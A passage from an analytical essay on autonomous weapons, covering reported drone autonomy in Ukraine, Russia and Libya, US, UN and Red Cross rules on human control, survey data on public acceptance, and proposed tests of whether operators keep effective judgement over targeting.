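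The Hornet figure also doesn't show who chose the targets. Janes, the defence publisher Rozouvan writes for, describes the drone's optical system as able to detect, track and attack targets autonomously. Zhluktenko describes the same drone as an example of target lock, and says that every system now on the battlefield keeps a person in the loop to a considerable extent. A Russian security source told the news agency Tass that most of Ukraine's drones fly to their targets "autonomously" along pre-programmed routes, but a drone that follows a fixed route to fixed coordinates doesn't choose its target.

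Percentages of automation can be just as misleading. Ukraine's defence ministry says developers have automated up to 95% of the process of intercepting enemy drones, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. The operator picks the target and the system does everything else, so the remaining 5% includes the choice of what to attack. In a New York Times report reposted by JL (2026), Maria Varenikova counted only dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones between November and June.

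The available hit rates are older. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes her finding that such systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These are probably much the same estimate, since a force needs five to ten drones on average for each hit if each has a 10–20% chance of success, and fewer than two at 70–80%.

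Bondar's figures imply about a fivefold improvement, but another baseline suggests a smaller one. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually controlled drones hit their targets 30–50% of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The 70–80% rate is roughly double that. The two baselines may cover different drones, distances and levels of jamming.

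Target lock can make an operator more powerful. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that a Ukrainian pilot known as Mex hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away and said he couldn't have reached it without extra guidance. A pilot whose drones usually crash has little effect on which vehicles survive. Target lock gives the pilot more influence over the result, but the pilot can no longer change it in the last few seconds.

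Ukraine also wants autonomy so that one person can control many drones, which would leave less attention for each target.

### Assaults with no soldiers present

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones, without infantry. Operators controlled the machines from a distance, so people still made the decisions.

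A later attack shows how much those people could still decide. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. By its account, drones and an explosive-laden robot had struck the soldiers' position, and another robot was approaching when the survivors held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators held back the attack and used a drone to guide the soldiers to Ukrainian lines. The operators therefore still had the power to refuse to kill that Leveringhaus describes, even though no attackers were on the ground. To spare the soldiers, a robot programmed to destroy the position would have needed to recognise a handwritten sign.

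Operators aren't necessarily safe or far away. Ukrainian military sources cited by ISW say that Russian forces hunt for drone operators as well as ground robots.

*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for six months in 2026, expects remote piloting to remove soldiers from danger first and autonomous systems that attack targets to come next. Fedorov also says that drones now inflict about 95% of Russian casualties along the front. Most of those drones had a pilot, so the figure does not measure the use of autonomous weapons.

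### Drones that choose their own targets

A drone that searches for targets needs software to choose them, a task that target lock leaves to the pilot. The software compares each object in view with the categories it has learned, and the drone attacks when the match is close enough.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevented human control. The public evidence that they have done so in combat is much thinner than the evidence for target lock:

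| Case | Reported behaviour | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, mid-2024 | Searched an area and attacked what they found | One drone developer's account |
| Ukrainian drone in Crimea, by July 2026 | Chose targets without a radio link | Fedorov's statement |
| Russian V2U drone, from 2025 | Can choose targets after launch | Ukrainian analysis of recovered drones |
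| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Flew to a petrol station and chose its final target there | Wreckage and code that Ukrainian investigators examined |

The Chasiv Yar claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads a Ukrainian drone company that was not involved in the test. He told New Scientist that the quadcopters flew to a front-line area and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they would attack any target there. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that there were ten. There was apparently no video of the attacks, but human pilots later sent drones to look and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Because people died on that front line every day, the bodies are weak evidence that the drones killed anyone. McAuliffe also questions whether pre-programmed drones selected targets independently.

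Kyiv has not confirmed the test and has a reason not to, since its defence ministry's guidelines require a person to verify the target before the final attack. Fedorov was more open about Crimea after losing his post. According to Kramer, he said Ukraine had used strikes there to test a drone that chose its own targets, but had not mass-produced it.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, falls between target lock and open search. Ukraine said some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along planned routes, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the airbases and routes in advance, which left far less to the software than an open battlefield would.

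McAuliffe reports that late-2025 versions of Russia's V2U drone had no equipment for external communication, so nobody could steer them after launch. This doesn't establish whether the drones were searching for targets or following a fixed route.

The Zaporizhzhia case has better evidence because investigators recovered software. On 6 July 2026, a drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found drones with cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, and they said its code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that without the code, the missing antennas could have meant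 only that the drones were following a pre-programmed route.

The evidence still comes mainly from one side of the war. New York Times reporters saw two unexploded drones from other attacks and photographed their computers, which Nvidia confirmed it had made. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Bondar said that, if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

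Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) calls the weapon fully autonomous, while McAuliffe calls its autonomy partial. They broadly agree that a person sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software was to pick an object, probably a propane tank.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tank. A pilot might have avoided the building, but a pilot with the same orders would still have attacked a petrol station in a city. If the investigators are right, people made the most important choice, and the drone's selection of a tank did not directly cause these deaths.

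Russia continues to develop weapons that can complete an attack without their operator. According to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska adds that some Russian designs can also find and select targets, but this does not establish whether the drones that hit Kyiv did.

### Libya and the missing record

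The most famous claim about an autonomous attack predates all of these. In March 2020, forces allied with Libya's UN-backed government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes.

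The panel's wording does not show that a machine decided to kill a person, though many news reports took it as the first time one had. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapons carried out which attacks. The panel said that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", but it described no attack in which one picked a target. The Kargu-2 can operate both autonomously and manually, as KPBS (2021) notes, so its wreckage would not show which mode it was in. Haftar's forces suffered heavy casualties, but from several kinds of weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

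The manufacturer later denied that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator, although it had an obvious interest in doing so. A recording of the drone's mode and video might have settled the question. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned more because some Russian drones failed to explode and one computer was unencrypted. They would have had little more evidence than the panel had in Libya if the drones had worked and been better secured.

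### From one vehicle to a whole valley

Target-lock software may already do most of what a search requires. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda quoted a user of one Ukrainian system as saying its AI could detect a target a kilometre away and put a box around it before the pilot had seen it. If the same drone can steer itself to whatever is in the box, the remaining step is to remove the pilot's confirmation. That could be a small change to the program, though making the drone choose targets reliably would be much harder.

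The change is larger for the operator. A pilot who locks onto a vehicle has looked at it, but an officer who sends a drone to search has approved only a description, and perhaps nobody has looked at the vehicle the drone hits. How much this matters depends on what else could match the description before the search ends.

Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for an armoured one, independently each time, and no real armoured vehicle appears. The chance of at least one false match is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, where *n* is the number of civilian vehicles the drone examines:

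| Search | Civilian vehicles examined | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| A short stretch of road for ten minutes | 2 | 2% |
| The whole road for an hour | 20 | 18% |
| The valley for a day, using several drones | 200 | 87% |

All three rows use the same software. Moving from target lock to the first search might therefore reduce human agency less than extending that search across the valley, which needs no new software. If the software made a tenth as many mistakes, searching the valley would still carry an 18% chance of a false match, the same as searching the road for an hour with the original software.

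An officer who knows that the road is closed to civilians might reasonably accept a brief search. But small risks can add up across a campaign. If the army carries out 100 searches, each with a 2% risk of a false match, it should expect about two false matches, without knowing where they will occur.

Limiting a weapon to certain types of target helps only if the description excludes people and objects that should not be attacked. Few civilian objects look like a bomber parked on a military airfield. The Chasiv Yar drones were reportedly set to attack any target in their area, which could have included wounded soldiers or Ukrainian troops. In Zaporizhzhia, a weapon that recognised propane tanks perfectly would still have attacked a civilian petrol station.

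An area limit also depends on the drone locating itself correctly. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes how, when jamming disrupts satellite navigation, Ukrainian drones find their position by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. If a searching drone matches the land below it to the wrong valley, it could apply its area limit as programmed and still attack in the wrong place.

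A small quadcopter's battery usually limits a search to well under an hour in the air. A sleeper drone can wait on the ground for longer, but its pilot still decides when to attack. If an army replaced the pilot with software that recognises vehicles, the drone would be something close to a mine that can chase its target.

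## Where law, military policy and public opinion draw the line

If a sleeper drone attacked lorries with no pilot controlling it, US military policy would class it as an autonomous weapon. The same policy exempts a mine buried beside a road, although the mine can't distinguish a lorry from a school bus. Rules on autonomous weapons differ in where they set the cut-off and what they require people to do on each side of it.

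### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012, and its January 2023 revision was still in force in spring 2026. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on an aircraft chosen by the pilot is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

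The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires extra approval for them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces can use it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised defences against attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for an "urgent military need", though Congress now requires the department to report any waiver.

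Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must also be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government white paper explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, but they don't have to control it by hand.

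The department must also train operators and test whether the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from the operator. When the officer sends an unlinked drone along the valley road for two hours, choosing the road and the hours might count as appropriate judgement. But the drone couldn't request input, so its software would have to detect any problem and break off by itself.

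The directive sets no minimum review time and no maximum search area. Its requirement for human judgement applies to what a weapon's design allows, which may differ from how a headquarters uses the weapon. For example, a console that lets an officer study a target for half an hour would comply even if the commander's deadline left the officer only 20 seconds. The commander would still have a duty to take appropriate care.

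### What the United Nations experts agreed

American diplomats used similar language at the Geneva talks in March 2026, when they opposed the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The report that the experts adopted in September refers to both control and judgement. According to the chair's summary in a United Nations transcript, the report requires both control and judgement to ensure that these weapons comply with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people should exercise them.

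Governments disagree about what this requires a person to do. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said that the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. On Turkey's reading, a machine may act autonomously within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes. A government that accepted the text on these terms could still launch the unlinked drone.

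The agreed definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, examines a late change in what counts as the system. Earlier drafts required its parts to be "functionally integrated", which would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only a combination "operating together". That combination may change from one attack to the next in a network where one sensor finds a target, a separate program confirms it and another unit fires.

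Sari suggests that states might then have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon. These reviews could cover some of the data fusion that worries Davidovic, but probably only where no operator intervenes. If an officer has to approve each target, an army can argue that the definition doesn't apply, however little the officer knows.

Austria did not name the delegations it blamed for last-minute changes, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among them. It reports that the final text lost references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also now covers only international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, whereas earlier versions covered all international law.

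The references to design matter because an operator's judgement can disappear long before a battle. By Hawley's account of Patriot, it was lost when the army designed the software and the training. The chair's summary still offers some protection, because it mentions measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. The chair also described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This is weaker than requiring reliability, because an officer may understand that a drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for an armoured one. A text confined to the law of war also doesn't address the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, that a government could turn autonomous weapons on its own citizens.

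The text may have lost a more specific safeguard, a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. American and Russian delegates removed it during about 15 hours of amendments, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026). Human Rights Watch does not list this deletion and says the final text still affirms the need for human control and judgement. If both accounts are right, the text keeps the general duty but no longer requires this check.

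### Two more years of talks

By September, 70 of the treaty's 128 members supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. But the treaty works by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough at the Review Conference in November. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

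In the headline, Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. But RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia had deliberately stalled while the United States looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States still opposed a binding treaty, as did Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. The September text is a non-binding set of agreed elements.

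### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants rules that go beyond existing law. In August 2026, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) backed the draft's prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under its proposal, all other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for limits on the area, duration and scale of their use.

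The restriction on targets deals with objects whose status can change. A bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian service by the time a weapon finds it. A tank's status is much less likely to change. The December 2025 draft included this restriction, but the later draft that the experts received in July left out both it and the ban on targeting people. The Red Cross argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons that target people wouldn't pose a serious risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

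As in the valley example, a longer and wider search is more likely to end in an attack on a civilian vehicle, even with the same software. A rule based only on whether the machine selects the target would treat a brief search and a day-long one alike. A limit on area and duration, such as one hour on one closed road, would allow the safer, brief search and forbid the day-long one, and an officer could check it before launch.

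The restriction on targets would have ruled out the attack in Zaporizhzhia, if investigators are right that the drone's software was looking for a propane tank. It would also stop armies from sending autonomous drones to hunt ordinary lorries that the enemy uses to carry ammunition. A person would have to select each lorry, which may be impossible where jamming cuts the link to the drone. States that want to use autonomy to overcome jamming therefore have a strong reason to resist this limit, whatever they think of human judgement in principle.

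### Pressure on governments and suppliers

Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in June 2026 that British defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that people always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. Britain's published 2022 policy had already used a more flexible phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement".

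The official was openly describing the competitive pressure in the model of rival armies. A senior American special operations officer was more cautious, saying that troops must be careful that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

Suppliers can also limit military use of their AI. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed the AI company Anthropic to loosen its terms for military use of its model Claude. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight and for mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give the government unrestricted use, according to *What role should AI play in decisions about life and death?*, an article by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that wants binding rules.

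Anthropic's restriction depended on what the whole weapon did, not on how much Claude contributed to it. US forces continued to use Claude in the war on Iran, where it supplied information to Maven. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't prevent this use, because officers formally approved the targets. Yet a language model that shapes the evidence might have more influence over which places a force attacks than one that only steers a drone to a target somebody has chosen.

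OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which reportedly stipulated that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required. That condition applies only where some other rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate judgement but doesn't require a person to control every attack, so the condition may restrict less than it appears to.

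### Two attacks under different rules

Rules so far either restrict a specific machine function, usually target selection, or require human judgement suited to the context. Two attacks described earlier show how much this choice matters. In one, an officer in Gaza approves a name from Lavender's list after about 20 seconds. In the other, a Ukrainian pilot locks a drone onto a warehouse, and the drone completes the attack after losing its link.

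| Rule | Officer with 20 seconds | Pilot whose drone loses its link |
|---|---|---|
| US definition of an autonomous weapon | Not covered, since a person approves the target | Not covered, since a person selected the target |
| UN definition | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, unless the drone can also choose targets itself |
| Red Cross ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Not covered, although the target is a person | Not covered |
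| Judgement that suits the context | Probably inadequate | Probably adequate if little can change before impact |

If the line is drawn at target selection, both attacks fall on the same side. But the pilot's navigator had compared the building with a map, while the officer in Gaza mainly checked that the target was a man. The pilot kept most of the informed judgement, although he could not intervene during the last seconds of the flight. The officer could refuse at any time but had almost no basis for deciding whether to.

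Because the UN definition depends on what a weapon can do, it could also classify two identical attacks differently. If an update gives the drone a search mode that the pilot never uses, the drone might count as autonomous even when the pilot selects the warehouse exactly as before. Inspectors can't tell from wreckage which mode was on, so defining autonomy by capability is a sensible precaution, but it means a drone can be reclassified as autonomous without anything changing for its operator.

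A standard of judgement fits the two attacks better because it allows for what the person knew. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a tank on an empty plain but far too little to decide whether a man belongs to an armed group. The pilot's attack would look worse if the warehouse stood beside a busy market, since someone could walk into the drone's path during the dive. The law of war already uses such a standard. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances.

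The weakness of such a standard is that the army usually decides what the circumstances allow. A commander who needs more targets can describe 20 seconds as appropriate, then 15, and outsiders rarely see the records that would contradict this. Directive 3000.09 also applies only to weapons, so software that just produces a list of names may fall outside its judgement requirement. A rule that bars machines from a particular function is harder to weaken gradually, but an army can comply by adding an "approve" button, even if the officer presses it by reflex.

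The designs work better together. A rule could forbid weapons from selecting targets outside a fixed area and time, and also require anyone who approves a target to examine evidence that doesn't come from the software's recommendation. In Gaza, the second requirement would have mattered more than a ban on autonomous weapons, because people approved the targets. For a drone that searches for its own targets, the limit on area and time would matter most, because nobody sees the target before the strike.

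### What the public accepts

Public support for military AI might fall a little with each increase in automation, or it might collapse once humans no longer take part in decisions. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7.

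| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommends evacuation routes during combat | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

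Support was lower for lethal than for non-lethal uses in every country. The three non-lethal uses received fairly similar ratings, but support for lethal uses fell with each increase in autonomy, and the drop from a human in the loop to full autonomy was larger than for non-lethal uses. The public therefore seems to accept a good deal of automation until a machine can kill without a person's involvement.

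The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, but only Britain's average, 3.89, fell below the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) The question described a defence system, and an autonomous weapon used to attack might have been less popular.

The survey can't show exactly where support drops between the last two steps. It included no scenario in which the machine attacks unless a person vetoes it, so the final step skips one of the arrangements in the valley example. The scenarios also differ in more than automation. Planning a future air strike leaves time for review, while suggesting attacks during combat may not. Each respondent also saw several uses, so some may have rated them further apart because they noticed the contrast, a problem Wen and colleagues warned about for ratings of control.

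The reasons behind people's ratings give some support to the idea that full autonomy is a separate moral threshold. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether people objected in principle to machines making decisions about life and death. This objection had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together (standardised coefficient −0.02), but it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system alone (−0.17). People who held the principle apparently applied it only to that system and judged the other uses on other grounds. Belief in the general benefits of AI was a much stronger predictor in both analyses, at 0.63 and 0.74.

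Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support, so most of the variation was among people in the same country. The survey didn't include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people may have firmer views. The interviews also took place before the war on Iran and the strike on the school in Minab.

Respondents who accepted AI that identifies targets for air strikes may have pictured an analyst studying each target. The question did not specify a review time or an error rate. Researchers could test whether public acceptance depends on a person being present or on what that person can do by telling half the respondents in a survey that the analyst would have 20 seconds to review each target.

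## Tests that could show an operator has lost effective agency

The rules give no numbers for "appropriate" human judgement, but an army can measure what its officers notice in the time they have, because it owns the logs and can stage exercises. An inspector with access to both could run the same tests. Outside researchers usually have to work from published records, leaks and interviews.

### Seven indicators

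No single measurement covers every component of operator agency, and each one can give a false impression.

| Indicator | What it measures | Data needed | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision, against the time a proper check takes | Opportunity for informed judgement | Screen logs; timed checks by experienced analysts | Most decisions take far less time than the check | Officers may have studied the target earlier, or left the screen open |
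| Override rate | How often operators depart from the machine's advice | Log of nominations and decisions | Rate well below the machine's known error rate | Stays low when the machine is right; random rejections raise it |
| Share of planted errors caught | Informed judgement | Exercise with known false nominations | Few caught, or a steep fall as workload rises | Errors may be too obvious, too obscure or too frequent |
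| Access to evidence the machine did not supply | Whether operators could discover a mistake | List of available sources; record of which ones officers opened | Officers see only the machine's summary | Two sources may repeat the same outdated record |
| Success in aborting attacks in time | Ability to intervene | Trials with unexpected reasons to abort, including under jamming | Many aborts come too late | Operators who expect an abort react faster |
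| Targets per reviewer | Workload | Staff rosters; hourly nomination counts | More targets than a reviewer can check in a shift | Averages hide surges, and some targets are harder than others |
| Ability to work with the system switched off | Retained skill | Regular exercises without the software | Results get worse from year to year | Slower work may be just as accurate |

An experiment has to establish how long a proper check takes. Organisers could give experienced analysts a set of nominations with no deadline and record how long they need to find the mistakes. In a scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, an allied intelligence team has spent 16 hours studying a target's movements, and an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The commander needs time to check the facts that would make the attack unlawful if they were wrong, but doesn't need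 to repeat all 16 hours of work.

Decision times are also hard to compare between systems. In an experiment on people overseeing a system, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that the range of available actions affected how long participants took to decide. An officer with only an "approve" button might therefore take a different amount of time from an equally careful officer with four options.

An abort test has to time the whole sequence from noticing a problem to stopping the weapon. Suppose an operator takes six seconds to notice an ambulance and react, the signal takes one second to arrive, and the drone needs three seconds to turn away. The operator can save the ambulance only if it appears at least ten seconds before impact. A test that checks only whether the abort button works would not measure this delay.

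### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is easy to calculate from a complete log, but it means little without the machine's error rate. Suppose the software makes an average of one mistake per 100 nominations. An officer who catches every mistake rejects 1% of nominations, while an officer who approves everything rejects none. Over 200 nominations, there is a 13% chance that the software makes no mistakes, in which case the two officers have identical records. A third officer who rejects 1% of nominations at random has the same average override rate as the careful officer but catches almost no mistakes.

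If the software's error rate is 1%, an officer who catches every mistake has slightly less than a 5% chance of approving 300 nominations in a row. Such a run would be a good reason to investigate. To find the error rate, independent analysts would have to recheck a random sample of nominations, including some that officers approved.

If the 10% error rate that Israeli officers reported for Lavender applied generally, careful reviewers with good evidence should have rejected about one name in ten. Nobody has published how many names the reviewers actually rejected. The ResQu score has much the same limitation as the override rate, because it also depends on how often people depart from the machine's advice.

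### Planting errors in an exercise

Organisers who plant the errors themselves know exactly which nominations are wrong. Airports already use this method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. An army should do this only in training, because a false target that an operator approved during a war could get someone killed.

The results in this example are invented. A headquarters runs an exercise with 60 false nominations hidden among correct ones. Some are farm lorries labelled as armoured vehicles, and others are buildings whose military occupants left years ago. The reviewers don't know how many there are.

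If the reviewers catch none of the 60, their true catch rate is very probably below 5%. Reviewers who catch 5% of such errors in the long run would miss all 60 with a probability of 0.95^60, or 4.6%. If they catch 30, their true rate probably lies between 37% and 63%, from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval:

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60)

These ranges assume that catching one error does not make catching the next more or less likely. If all 60 errors rely on the same trick, reviewers who recognize it may catch them all, and the exercise is closer to one test than to 60. The errors therefore need to vary, and several reviewers should take part.

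Reviewers who tossed a coin over every nomination would also catch about 30 errors, but they would reject about half the correct nominations too. Organisers therefore also have to count the correct nominations that reviewers reject. A team that catches half the errors but rejects only 2% of the correct nominations can tell them apart to some extent.

To find the cause of a low score, organisers could give the same 60 errors to experienced analysts with unlimited time and every available source. If the analysts catch 57, the errors were detectable, and the reviewers probably lacked time, skill, evidence or the willingness to disagree with the software. Organisers can then give the reviewers extra time and new sources in separate tests to see which helps. For an error like the one at Minab, new sources would probably help more.

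### A slope or a cliff

To look for a threshold, organisers can repeat the exercise at higher workloads, with 60 new errors each time. Suppose two units, each with ten reviewers, get these results:

| Nominations per hour | Minutes per target | Errors caught by unit A | Errors caught by unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 54 | 54 |
| 40 | 15 | 47 | 53 |
| 60 | 10 | 39 | 51 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 32 | 22 |
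| 100 | 6 | 24 | 20 |

Unit A catches seven or eight fewer errors with each increase in nominations per hour, so its informed judgement declines gradually. Unit B copes well up to 60 nominations an hour, then catches 29 fewer errors at the next step. Organisers could locate this drop more precisely by testing unit B at 65, 70 and 75 nominations an hour.

With 60 errors at each workload, chance could explain any one of unit A's drops of 12 or 13 percentage points, but it couldn't plausibly explain the whole fall from 90% to 40%. Unit B's drop of 48 points is also too large to be chance, since the uncertainty is only about 15 points either way.

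The shape of a line still depends partly on the scale. Plotted against minutes per target, unit A's line gets steeper as the time shrinks. The unit loses less than one percentage point for each minute cut between 30 and 15 minutes, but about nine points per minute between 7.5 and 6. Unit B's line drops sharply on both scales, which makes the drop more convincing.

Neither graph shows a tipping point. To test for one, organisers have to let the reviewers rest and then bring the workload back down to 20 an hour. If unit B catches about 54 errors again, its loss was sharp but reversible. A lasting loss of skill would probably take months or years to develop, so the army would also need to test the same unit regularly with the software switched off, and see whether retraining restores its results. It should also vary the order of the workloads, because fatigue at the end of the exercise could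 otherwise be mistaken for overload.

The same method could test whether there is a boundary between analysis and choice, as laboratory researchers suspected. In some runs the software would only label vehicles, and in others it would also recommend which to attack. The workload and the difficulty of the errors would stay the same.

The test takes much longer when errors are as rare as they would be in real use. If one nomination in 100 is false, reviewers have to process 6,000 nominations to encounter 60 errors, and the five workloads together would take 685 hours. With one false nomination in ten, the workloads would take about 69 hours, but reviewers who keep finding errors are likely to look harder for the next one. The shorter exercise therefore gives something like a best case. A unit that fails it would probably do worse in war, and even a unit that passes might miss rare errors after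 months of good advice. An army could get closer to real conditions by spreading the planted errors over a year of routine training.

### Trials that measured felt control

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure human control but have tried few of them on operators. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* found only a few existing methods. One comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works on defence. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring whether people feel in control, whether the human-machine team follows written ethical guidelines, and whether the team's behaviour matches the people's own moral values.

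Researchers used a simulated pandemic to explore how much control people felt they had when working with AI. Seven health professionals decided whether to send patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, first on their own and then with three kinds of AI help. The researchers found no validated questionnaire about control for human-AI teams, so they wrote eight statements and used the participants' responses to guide interviews.

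When the AI only gave advice, the participants generally said they had adequate control, and all of them judged their decisions to be consistent with their own values. But many of them saw advice that differed from their own opinion as a reason to change their decision. They thought the AI represented what doctors would normally do. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best." In fact, the researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts.

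The trial was small, and every participant received the three kinds of help in the same order, so it can't establish how common this deference is. But it shows why an army shouldn't rely on asking officers whether they feel in control. Asking whether the outcome matched their values has a similar weakness, because the advice may already have changed what they consider right.

In later TNO research, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that control is meaningful only if people have enough time to decide and to become aware of the context. They applied some of their methods with military end users to envision how soldiers and robots could work together on a search and rescue task. Time also mattered in the pandemic trial, where participants said they had been under too much pressure to take in the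 AI's explanations properly. Armies that add explanations to a system should therefore check whether busy operators use them.

Felt control and performance can diverge in drivers too. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studied partly automated cars that sometimes failed without warning. It predicted that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. Complacency doesn't easily explain this, because one way of sharing control with the car gave drivers both a stronger feeling of control and faster reactions than another. The results supported none of the study's predictions about how behaviour would relate to this feeling. The safest approach is to record both felt control and performance, and not use either as a substitute for the other.

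### Proposals that still need a trial

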